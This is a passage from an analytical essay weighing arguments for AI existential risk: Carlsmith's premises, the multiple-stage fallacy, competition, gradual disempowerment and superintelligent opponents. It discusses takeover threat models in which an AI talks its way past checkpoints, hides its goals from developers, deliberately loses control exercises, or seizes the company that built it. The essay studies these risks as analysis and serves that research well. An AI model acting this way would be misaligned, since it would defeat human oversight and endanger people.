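These premises are much broader than the steps of a scenario. The fifth, for instance, covers takeover by hacking, weapons, persuasion or selling people services they come to depend on. So the 5% is the combined probability of many possible paths, and invented dates or characters did not lower it.

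Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact figures and suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, somebody without any strong incentive might build such a system out of scientific curiosity. If one accepts the six estimates, 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

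In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected estimates for the same argument from superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. They rated the first three premises as more likely than Carlsmith had, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but gave the fourth only 25%, the fifth 5% and the sixth 40%. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would be in a position to build dangerous systems, but they were far more confident that people would contain them. Their overall estimate was 1%, while their six medians multiply to only 0.2%. A group's medians don't have to multiply out to its overall median, but a fivefold gap is a reason not to take either number very literally.

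Part of this disagreement is about values rather than predictions. Whether the permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe depends partly on what the AI systems would do with that power and partly on what one thinks makes a future good. Carlsmith noted this about the sixth premise, and hardly changed the overall estimate in response to the superforecasters.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast forward, and it now expects that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Anyone who accepts that forecast should put Carlsmith's first premise, which allows until 2070, close to 100%. The second is also nearly certain, because companies are already competing to build AI agents. With both at 100% and the other four unchanged, the product is about 10%. But the other four need revising too. Carlsmith gave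 the third premise only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and that reason is much weaker if the systems arrive within a few years.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

This is an instance of a more general problem with multiplying probabilities, usually illustrated with an example from politics. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver divided the contest into six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% each, the remaining two stages implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump later won it.

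Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and finds three mistakes in it. The most important is that people don't properly imagine the earlier stages having happened when they estimate the later ones. A Trump who had won several states was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so Silver should have given the later stages much better odds. People forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, although Yudkowsky doesn't think this affected Silver's estimate much. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

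The first mistake matters most when it affects the whole chain. If we keep 50% for each of Silver's first four stages and use the markets' 74% for the last two together, the estimate rises only from 1.6% to 4.6%. If instead we give the first stage 50% and each later stage 80%, because every success shows that Trump is stronger than expected, it rises to 16%. We can't tell from one surprising nomination which of these figures was right in August 2015, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

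The checkpoints argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct is open to the same criticism. If each checkpoint has an even chance of stopping a superintelligence, it has about a 3% chance of getting past five. But an AI that had already talked its way past two checkpoints would probably be good at getting past the third.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, estimated the odds that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would succeed by dividing the process into many stages. Yudkowsky cited this estimate as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out alternative routes because one seemed far likelier than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he defends the method more generally, arguing that it makes people think through each step and protects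 them from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

Some outcomes require many things to go right and are therefore unlikely. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, because a drug has to pass every stage. An investor who didn't multiply the probabilities of passing each stage, for fear of committing a fallacy, would overestimate drugs' chances of success and soon run out of money.

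Even so, another participant in that discussion pointed out that it is hard to condition properly on the thirty stages in the cryonics estimate. If the first several went well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at most of the later stages. A forecaster would need to re-estimate the whole list after each success.

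Carlsmith anticipated much of this. Carlsmith explicitly raises the estimate for the fourth premise because it assumes the second and third are true, and an appendix restates the argument with fewer premises. A single estimate for the whole argument would still depend on all six conditions, and in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also warned that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many conditions it requires.

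Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called Carlsmith's 5% much too low and arrived at more than 77%. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can give either figure. Six premises at 90% each would give 53%, so the result depends heavily on whether the premises Carlsmith put at 40% and 65% should have been at 90%, and only arguments about the individual premises can settle that.

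### Many routes or one bottleneck

Soares also objected to the structure of the argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses the standard labels, calling Carlsmith's model conjunctive because catastrophe requires several conditions to all hold, and Soares's disjunctive because any one of several failures is enough.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, lists things that have to go right for humanity to survive. At least one leading organization needs enough time to build an aligned system. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology to less careful groups. If survival requires all of these, missing any one of them is enough for ruin. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

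This reverses the multiple-stage fallacy, as Soares recognizes. Suppose survival requires ten things, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, humanity has about a 0.1% chance of surviving. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the world will prove highly competent. If it does, each of the ten has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 45% chance. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of survival is now about 6%, roughly sixty times as high.

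Soares accepts that the items on the list are correlated and attributes the correlation to humanity's general competence. Adding items can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that Soares is wrong about that competence. The evidence for pessimism about it includes the American government's obstruction of private Covid testing early in the pandemic. So the 90% figure depends much more on a judgment about competence than on the number of items. Readers who expect governments and companies to respond far better to a visible AI threat than they did to Covid have a reason to reject that figure without disputing any item on the list.

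In a comment on Soares's essay, the blogger titotal objected that the argument depends on a different common factor, the unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Every item on the list could go wrong and the result might still be a damaging attack that people survived. If an AI had a 10% chance of winning such a contest, the risk from a single contest could not exceed 10%, however many failures might lead to one.

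In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who studies AI forecasts, identifies three steps common to every route in the usual argument: superhuman AI systems would pursue goals, those goals would be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and the systems could take control of the future. She sees gaps in each step. For example, an AI might pursue its goals in the limited way an employee does, without trying to control everything that could help. Its values might also differ from ours no more than one person's differ from another's.

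Defenders can reply that a step shared by every path to catastrophe can itself happen in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could let AI quickly outperform humans in science and engineering. (MIRI is the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.) If the argument is right, it makes one of the shared steps much more probable. But it doesn't make the others more probable, because an AI could be brilliant at engineering without wanting to control anything.

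Grace also says that AI systems could take control either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually gaining resources and power. Only the first route requires an AI to win a sudden conflict, so titotal's objection applies less to the second. We need to know which routes share this doubtful step before adding up their probabilities.

### What one path can establish

A causal path can prove that an outcome is possible and also set a minimum for its probability. If somebody can defend a probability for each step, the product is that minimum, since other routes can only add to it. Tversky and Kahneman accepted both uses of scenarios but warned against relying on them as the main way to estimate probability.

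The probability of one detailed path to catastrophe sets a minimum for the probability of catastrophe, but that minimum will usually be low. For a six-step path to have a 90% chance, each step would need a chance of about 98%, given the earlier steps. Six such figures would be hard to defend for AI systems that nobody has built. A claim that catastrophe is likely therefore needs reasons that apply to many paths at once.

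A critic who refutes one path lowers the probability of catastrophe only by the amount that path contributed. The probability would fall much further if the critic could show that no AI will be able to hide its goals from its developers, because many other paths also depend on an AI hiding its goals.

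## Structural arguments for AI catastrophe, premise by premise

Scientists often explain an outcome by a reason that holds for many possible paths to it. In *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983), the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses R. A. Fisher's account of why most animal species have about as many males as females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 200 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the average male has ten offspring and the average female 2.5. Parents who have more sons than usual will therefore have more grandchildren. If their young inherit the tendency, sons become more common until the advantage disappears. When males are in the majority, the same process favors daughters. Sober called this an equilibrium explanation because it shows that almost any history of births and deaths would have led to the same ratio.

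The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described a related kind of explanation, which they called program explanation. In their example, water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. One particular molecule struck the glass where it broke, but if that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the flask a moment later. Jackson and Pettit accept both the molecule and the water's temperature as explanations. We learn how this flask broke from the molecule, and that it would have broken anyway from the temperature.

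Both kinds of explanation need a reason why different paths lead to the same outcome. In Fisher's case, a force pushes the sex ratio back whenever it strays. With the flask, a vast number of molecules hit the glass, and any of a great many could break it. Such reasons don't always hold, and a thicker flask would not have broken. In 1967, the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained that some parasitic wasps have far more daughters than sons because brothers compete with one another to mate with their own sisters, so extra sons produce few extra grandchildren.

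A structural argument about AI also needs a reason of this sort. The four best-known arguments rely on competition, accumulating harm, institutions that no longer need people, and the advantage of a far more capable opponent.

### Competition and caution

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a careful engineer or a better-behaved user could have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third category, structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. Changing one person's behavior leaves a structural risk about as large as before. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

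Applied to AI developers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several developers are competing to build the most capable AI, and each expects to lose a great deal by falling behind.
2. Caution slows a developer down, while most of the harm from carelessness would fall on other people.
3. Nobody can make all the developers careful at once.
4. So developers take risks that they would all prefer to avoid, whichever of them is ahead.
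5. Sooner or later, one of these risks leads to catastrophe.

An invented example shows how the fourth step follows from the first three. Two equally matched companies can each skip a month of safety tests. Skipping them raises a company's chance of winning a $100 billion market by 10 percentage points, whatever the other company does. It also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $500 billion, which is everything its owners have. Ignoring harm to everybody else, each company expects to gain $10 billion and lose $5 billion by skipping the tests, so both skip them. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to about 2%.

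One objection is that AI may not be a race. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Benz and Ford got rich from cars, but the balance of power between countries didn't change and every developed country now has cars. Computers spread in much the same way. However, a mistaken belief in a race leads to the same haste as a real one. Lawfare quotes US defense secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI may also be an exception, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research can turn a small lead into a larger one.

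The strength of this pressure varies. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) treats it as settled that competition increases risk-taking when some of the harm would fall on others, and examines when the effect is mild or severe. Two of the factors are how much performance a country gives up for safety and how far ahead or behind it is. A developer with a long lead has time to be careful, and one that is hopelessly behind gains little by hurrying, so we should expect the most haste when competitors are nearly equal.

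There is good evidence both for and against the claim that caution is costly, and some of the evidence on each side comes from Uber. In 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an overcautious car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit.

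The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor continue the story in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Uber later had to sell its self-driving unit, partly because of its poor safety record. Cruise, another aggressive company, lost its license and then closed, while the cautious Waymo took the lead. So Uber's engineers became careless under competitive pressure, and the company suffered commercially for it. But this happened only after someone had died, and companies can't learn this way from an accident that nobody survives.

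Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the premise that nobody can make all developers careful. Steamboat companies, meatpackers, mines and airlines all cut corners on safety until regulators made them pay for the harm they caused. That remedy wouldn't work for human extinction, because no company could pay for the harm and nobody would be alive to be compensated. Inspections and licenses avoid this problem because they apply before the harm happens.

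The problem is harder between countries, because no government stands above them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unsafe AI would mostly hurt the country that adopted it. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. But their analysis leaves out military AI, which is where Hegseth wants to hurry. An AI that escaped human control also wouldn't stay within one country's borders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more hopeful about diplomacy than their argument might suggest. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, in which even rivals agreed to limit a dangerous technology.

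The last step of the competition argument, from carelessness to catastrophe, is the weakest. Carelessness causes accidents of every size, and most industries that cut corners have never come close to ending civilization. The argument needs a mechanism that turns ordinary carelessness into catastrophe, and people who make it usually take that mechanism from one of the other three arguments.

### The pauses of 2026

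Leading AI companies have recently paused some training, although a simple version of this argument implies that they would lose too much by doing so. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model receives rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

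Anthropic went further, though no incident had prompted it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which means giving up sales.

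These are real sacrifices. If the leading American companies are still as close together as they were in 2025, one of them could lose its lead by stopping for six weeks. So it is false that no leading developer can bear the losses from stopping.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a different claim, that one actor's restraint hardly changes the overall risk. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) fits this claim well. The project's forecasters estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay's length.

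That estimate comes from a model, and competition explains only part of it. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, so some of the progress that the delay doesn't prevent will be its own. The forecasters also estimated a change in dates, whereas Amodei wants the time for safety work. If the company used six weeks to fix a serious security weakness, that could reduce the risk by much more than a delay of two or three days would. We would learn more from seeing whether rivals also slow down, and whether Anthropic would extend the delay if the work isn't finished in January.

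### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken societies until some event sets off a collapse from which they can't recover. Bales's model of several simultaneous crises relies on much the same mechanism. The accumulative argument has four premises:

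1. AI causes many harms that are serious but survivable.
2. These harms make one another worse, and they damage societies' ability to recover faster than people can repair it.
3. Beyond some threshold, a modest shock is enough to start a general collapse.
4. The collapse is permanent.

Kasirzadeh groups the harms into manipulation, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, all five are well advanced when a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, riots follow, and years of fabricated news make it hard to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The cyberattack triggers the catastrophe, but another shock could have done the same in a world already so fragile.

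The important question about the second premise is how many further harms each harm causes. Suppose one harm leads on average to r others of the same size, each of those leads to r more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the total harm is twice the initial harm, and with r at 0.9 it is ten times as large. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit. Kasirzadeh describes many ways one harm could lead to another, such as automated trading programs that amplify each other's errors. These examples give reason to think r is above zero, but the argument works only if r reaches 1 and stays there long enough for societies to collapse.

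People's efforts to defend themselves lower r. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument leaves out these efforts and includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organize.

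Kasirzadeh mentions that resistance could make the problem worse, since a government may answer protests against surveillance with more surveillance. Resistance can backfire in this way, but to forecast collapse we would need to know how often it does and how often it works. Jedlička also sees a potential for violence, because people who depend on AI and people who lose by it could come into conflict well before anyone builds a superintelligence, just because they expect one. The objection is therefore a reason to think a slow, unopposed decline is less likely, but not that the future is much safer.

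Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse would spread widely, but it isn't a reason to think that the collapse would be permanent. Most economies recovered from Covid within a few years.

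Another worry is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes that a network of agencies watch for dangerous thresholds, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. That seems sensible as policy, but Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds to later research, so for now we can't use the argument to judge how near we are to one.

A more modest argument avoids most of these difficulties. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) claim only that existing kinds of AI could make other disasters more likely or weaken our response to them, so their argument doesn't require AI to bring down a civilization by itself. For example, belief in an AI arms race could discourage the United States and China from cooperating and raise the chance of a war between them, even if neither country ever built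 a superintelligence. But they deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so they don't show that AI increases the danger overall.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose control without a hostile AI or any sudden jump in ability. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. This need gives people influence over institutions, even where they have few formal rights. If AI could fill these roles, the influence might disappear. The main premises, objections and replies are:

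| Premise | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most of what people do in the economy, culture and government | People will move to new work, such as supervising AI | AI may learn the new work as quickly as people do |
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Laws and elections also protect people whom no employer needs, such as pensioners | Laws and elections depend on officials, police and soldiers, whom AI could also replace |
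| Competition punishes institutions that keep people in charge | Countries differ, and some will choose to keep people in charge | Those countries may fall behind in wealth and weapons |
| People can't regain their influence later | They will protest, strike and vote before they lose it | They may not notice in time, and AI could help governments to suppress protest |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They point out that whatever people automate becomes cheap, so spending shifts to work that machines can't yet do. But if AI eventually does everything better and more cheaply, no such work will remain, unless laws require a human or customers insist on one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that artificial general intelligence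 promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need people, and one of the main sources of human influence will survive.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence about whether institutions serve people only because the institutions need them. Political scientists have often found that governments with large oil revenues, which don't depend much on taxing their citizens, tend to be less democratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently last for several decades after the need that helped create them has faded, at least where the government still relies on human officials and soldiers.

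The premise about competition plays much the same role as the corrective force in Fisher's account of the sex ratio. If a country keeps people in charge, competition has to push it back toward handing over power, or different countries will end up with different outcomes. Jedlička expects such differences, and finds a single "global and permanent" loss of influence unlikely, because the European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States regulates lightly. The argument withstands this objection only if competitive pressure between countries is very strong. It therefore shares a premise with the argument about careless developers, and a treaty that relieved the pressure would weaken both.

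Writing the argument out as a causal path can make it look weaker than it is. The flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* covers only the loss of work and income, and a government could block that path by paying everyone a generous allowance. But people who depended on money from institutions that didn't need them might still have very little influence, so blocking the path would not refute the original argument.

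Kulveit and colleagues think people could prevent the outcome through research, regulation and international coordination, although it would take substantial effort.

### A far more capable opponent

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. When an ice cube drops into hot water, it is hard to predict where each molecule will go but easy to predict that the ice will melt. They treat a game against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, in the same way. An amateur will lose, and nobody has to know the moves to predict it. A person who could predict every move would be able to play as well as Stockfish. That is why they don't think their own story of a takeover needs to be accurate. Their argument goes roughly like this:

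1. Somebody builds an AI that is far more capable than humanity at planning, science and persuasion.
2. It pursues goals that conflict with human survival.
3. In such a conflict there are many ways to win, and the more capable side will find one.
4. So the AI wins, although nobody can say how.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison in the first premise. They think we should compare AI with people who have AI tools of their own. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. But they admit that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If other activities become like chess in this respect, AI tools won't give people an independent defense.

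Grace's doubts about what goals an AI would have apply to the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers don't choose an AI's goals piece by piece. They train it until it behaves well, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training. This makes unintended goals quite likely, but showing that those goals would be deadly takes a further argument.

The chess comparison supports only the third premise, and its force comes from a long record of games. Chess players have ratings based on their results, and the expected score of the stronger player is

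E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference between the ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 91%, and an 800-point lead gives 99%. We can be confident about Stockfish because the ratings summarize an enormous number of games, including many between people and machines. In 1960 it would have been much harder to say whether a computer could ever beat the world champion.

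The winner is also easy to predict in chess because both players know all the rules, whereas nobody knows every move possible in a conflict with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think this favors the AI, which could exploit facts about the world that people haven't discovered. But not knowing the rules also makes it harder to know what is impossible. For example, some plans may need months of experiments that no amount of thinking can replace.

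The starting position matters too. A decent club player will usually beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen and both rooks. A new AI starts without factories, power stations or armies, while people have all of them. But people may hand over a great deal to AI before any conflict begins.

In some games, ability helps only up to a point. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, because every well-played game is a draw. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests are similar. Much of what decides an election is unpredictable, so a far more capable forecaster would do only slightly better than a good human team.

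### What could replace the record of games

Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for stating this last belief as a testable prediction. In April 2025, they wrote that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems have since taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

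Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which is a statistical tie. Their lead was about 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has barely held so far. If AI pulls far ahead, forecasting will look more like chess, where AI is much better than people. If AI stays level with the professionals, Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence that both are near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

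AI persuasion needs better tests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people in existing studies often had little to lose by giving in. In one study, some participants stood to lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. A more informative test would be whether an AI can talk trained guards into breaking a rule when the guards know it will try and they stand to lose their own money if it succeeds.

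The closest thing to rated games would be repeated exercises in which an AI tries to carry out a forbidden task while people, helped by other AI systems, try to stop it. Developers could run them with successive models and measure how quickly the AI's win rate rises with its ability. The results would apply only to the models and safeguards tested, and a misaligned AI might lose on purpose. Still, if the defenders kept winning as the gap in ability grew, the third premise would be less plausible.

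Ivan Arreguín-Toft found in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) that the side with far greater material power won about 70% of wars between unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998, but fewer than half of those fought after 1950. It is therefore risky to infer victory from a large advantage. However, the stronger side often had less at stake and could go home, as the United States did from Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft also measured power by populations and armies, and in a conflict with an AI, people would at first have more of both. So we can't use his results to estimate how much an advantage in ability would be worth.

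The claim that humanity would lose to a vastly more capable opponent is plausible, but less certain than the prediction that a person would lose a chess game to Stockfish. We don't yet know how large the gap in ability would be, what each side would start with, or how much ability matters in this kind of contest.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a structural argument, but theirs is a reason to expect safety. They argue that a new AI method has little effect until somebody turns it into a product, people start to use it, and organizations change how they work, and that each of these stages takes time. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against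 itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but because mistakes on the road can kill people, this took two decades.

If AI spreads at this pace, people have time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on giving AI the right goals than on ordinary engineering safeguards, such as audits, limited access to sensitive systems, and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. To deal with misuse, they favor resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Secure computers help protect a hospital from both human hackers and AI, and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA make it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon.

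This argument doesn't specify a causal path either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that people connected with *AI 2027* keep asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. They decline to answer because they think such forecasts make sense only to people who already accept the other side's assumptions. It is fair to ask them why change should be slow in all the different possible futures. They answer that the limits on AI lie largely outside it, in laws, habits and the time experiments take, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

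*AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. The limits also have exceptions. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. AI companies are another exception, because they can use a new model in their own research before it has any customers. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. The model that led OpenAI to stop training in September was also a research model, although the guide says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

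Narayanan and Kapoor have come to take this possibility more seriously. In 2025 they hardly discussed AI that improves AI, because they didn't think it could overcome the outside limits. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) lists measuring progress toward it as the first item on their new organization's research agenda. They still see a large gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced quickly, and open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

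Another problem with resilience is that somebody has to pay for it. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defense against AI risks, and the essay on government intervention describes the American government's record on it as underwhelming. Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer it to restricting access to the best models, because they think restrictions would gain only a few months before other developers caught up. They may be right about what governments should do, but defenses that governments haven't built don't lower the risk today.

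Slow adoption is a good reply to the arguments about accumulating harm and gradual disempowerment, because in both, AI has to spread through society before it does most of its damage. It is a much weaker reply to the argument about a far more capable opponent, because an AI that took control of the company that built it wouldn't need anybody else to adopt it first.

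## Overdetermination: the case that a great war would have come anyway

Some historians argue that structural causes would have led to a great war even without the Sarajevo crisis. The British historian F. H. Hinsley, for instance, believed that "some other crisis would have precipitated a great war at no distant date". *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) collects essays by scholars who accept some version of this argument and by others who think the war was contingent.

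People who say that war would have come anyway may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The war was inevitable | From some date on, nobody could have prevented it | A realistic way out after that date |
| The war was very probable | Most of the futures realistically open to Europe included a great war | Evidence that conditions like Europe's usually pass without one |
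| The war was overdetermined | Europe had at least two sets of causes, each sufficient for war | A single cause that every such set needed |
| Many triggers would have done | Several kinds of crisis could have started the war | Evidence that only a rare kind of crisis could |

Overdetermination is different from inevitability. A person who falls from an airplane without a parachute will almost inevitably die, but the death isn't overdetermined, because the fall is its only cause. If two members of a firing squad both hit the prisoner's heart, the death is overdetermined, yet a pardon that morning would have prevented it. A dry forest that would burn from a cigarette, a campfire or lightning may still not burn that summer if it rains.

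Hinsley claims that many triggers would have been enough to start "a great war" and that one of them would soon have come. This is easier to defend than the claim that the same war would have come. Britain and Russia were quarreling over Persia in 1914, and a war between them in 1916 would have made Hinsley right, though few people would call it the same war.

### Smokers and gas leaks

Goertz and Levy point out that some links in a causal path can be overdetermined while others are contingent. Suppose gas leaks into a house where four people smoke. The flame is overdetermined, because if one of them doesn't light a cigarette that evening, another will. But the gas leaks only because a plumber forgot to tighten a joint. The explosion needs both the flame and the gas, so it is contingent, however many people in the house smoke.

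Europe's division into two armed camps may have been overdetermined in this way. The powers had quarrels in the colonies, in the Balkans and in western Europe, and settling one would have left the others. It doesn't follow that the war was overdetermined, since the path to war had other steps.

Goertz and Levy also explain why scholars who agree that two causes were necessary still argue over which was more important. People usually pick the rarer one. When a smoker's house explodes, they blame a gas leak, because the smoker has lit thousands of cigarettes without an explosion. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, they blame the worker who lit the cigarette. Hinsley and Richard Ned Lebow disagree about how common crises that could have started the war were. Hinsley treats Sarajevo like the cigarette in the smoker's house, while Lebow, who thinks the war needed a very unusual crisis,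 treats it like the cigarette on the rig.

### How the restraints on war wore away

The American historian Paul Schroeder called the war "massively overdetermined" in 1972. The German historian Fritz Fischer had traced it to Germany's bid for world power. Schroeder objected that looking for a single driving cause was a mistake, because historians had already found many more plausible causes than were needed to bring about the war.

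This early version of the argument is weak. The number of plausible explanations partly reflects how many historians have looked for them. Schroeder also admitted that no set of these causes strictly implied the war, so by his own account the war wasn't overdetermined in the technical sense.

Schroeder makes a better argument in his later essay in the collection by Goertz and Levy. Europe had gone a century without a general war, and its great powers had not fought one another since 1871. Schroeder thought so long a peace must have had causes. On this view, we need to explain how governments postponed a great war for so long and why they failed to do so again in 1914.

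The best evidence that peace had causes comes from the three eastern empires. Austria and Russia were rivals in the Balkans from 1740 to 1914 and often came close to war, but they fought each other only in 1809 and 1812, when Napoleon dragged them into campaigns neither wanted. In the nineteenth century, the great powers often handled such disputes jointly, a practice known as the Concert of Europe. For example, they made Greece and other Balkan states stop their campaigns for Ottoman territory and kept the Ottomans from taking revenge.

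Schroeder argues that imperial competition gradually weakened this practice. He compares European politics to a poker game between heavily armed men, who wanted to win but kept the bets low enough that no loser would start shooting. The contest for colonies was more like Monopoly, where players try to drive one another out of the game. Over time, governments came to accept the methods of the colonial contest as normal.

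Schroeder's evidence in *Prudence vs Recklessness* (2025), an extract from a book of his essays, includes the confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Spanish-American War, Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa, and Japan's attack on Russia. In 1911 Italy attacked the Ottoman Empire to take Libya. Schroeder connects that attack directly with the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, in which Serbia and its neighbors drove the Ottomans out of most of their remaining European territory and then fought over the land they had taken.

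In his account, the important factor was that governments had repeatedly seen a state break the old rules and profit from it. He doesn't claim that the powers went to war in 1914 over colonies, and the main colonial rivals all ended up on the same side.

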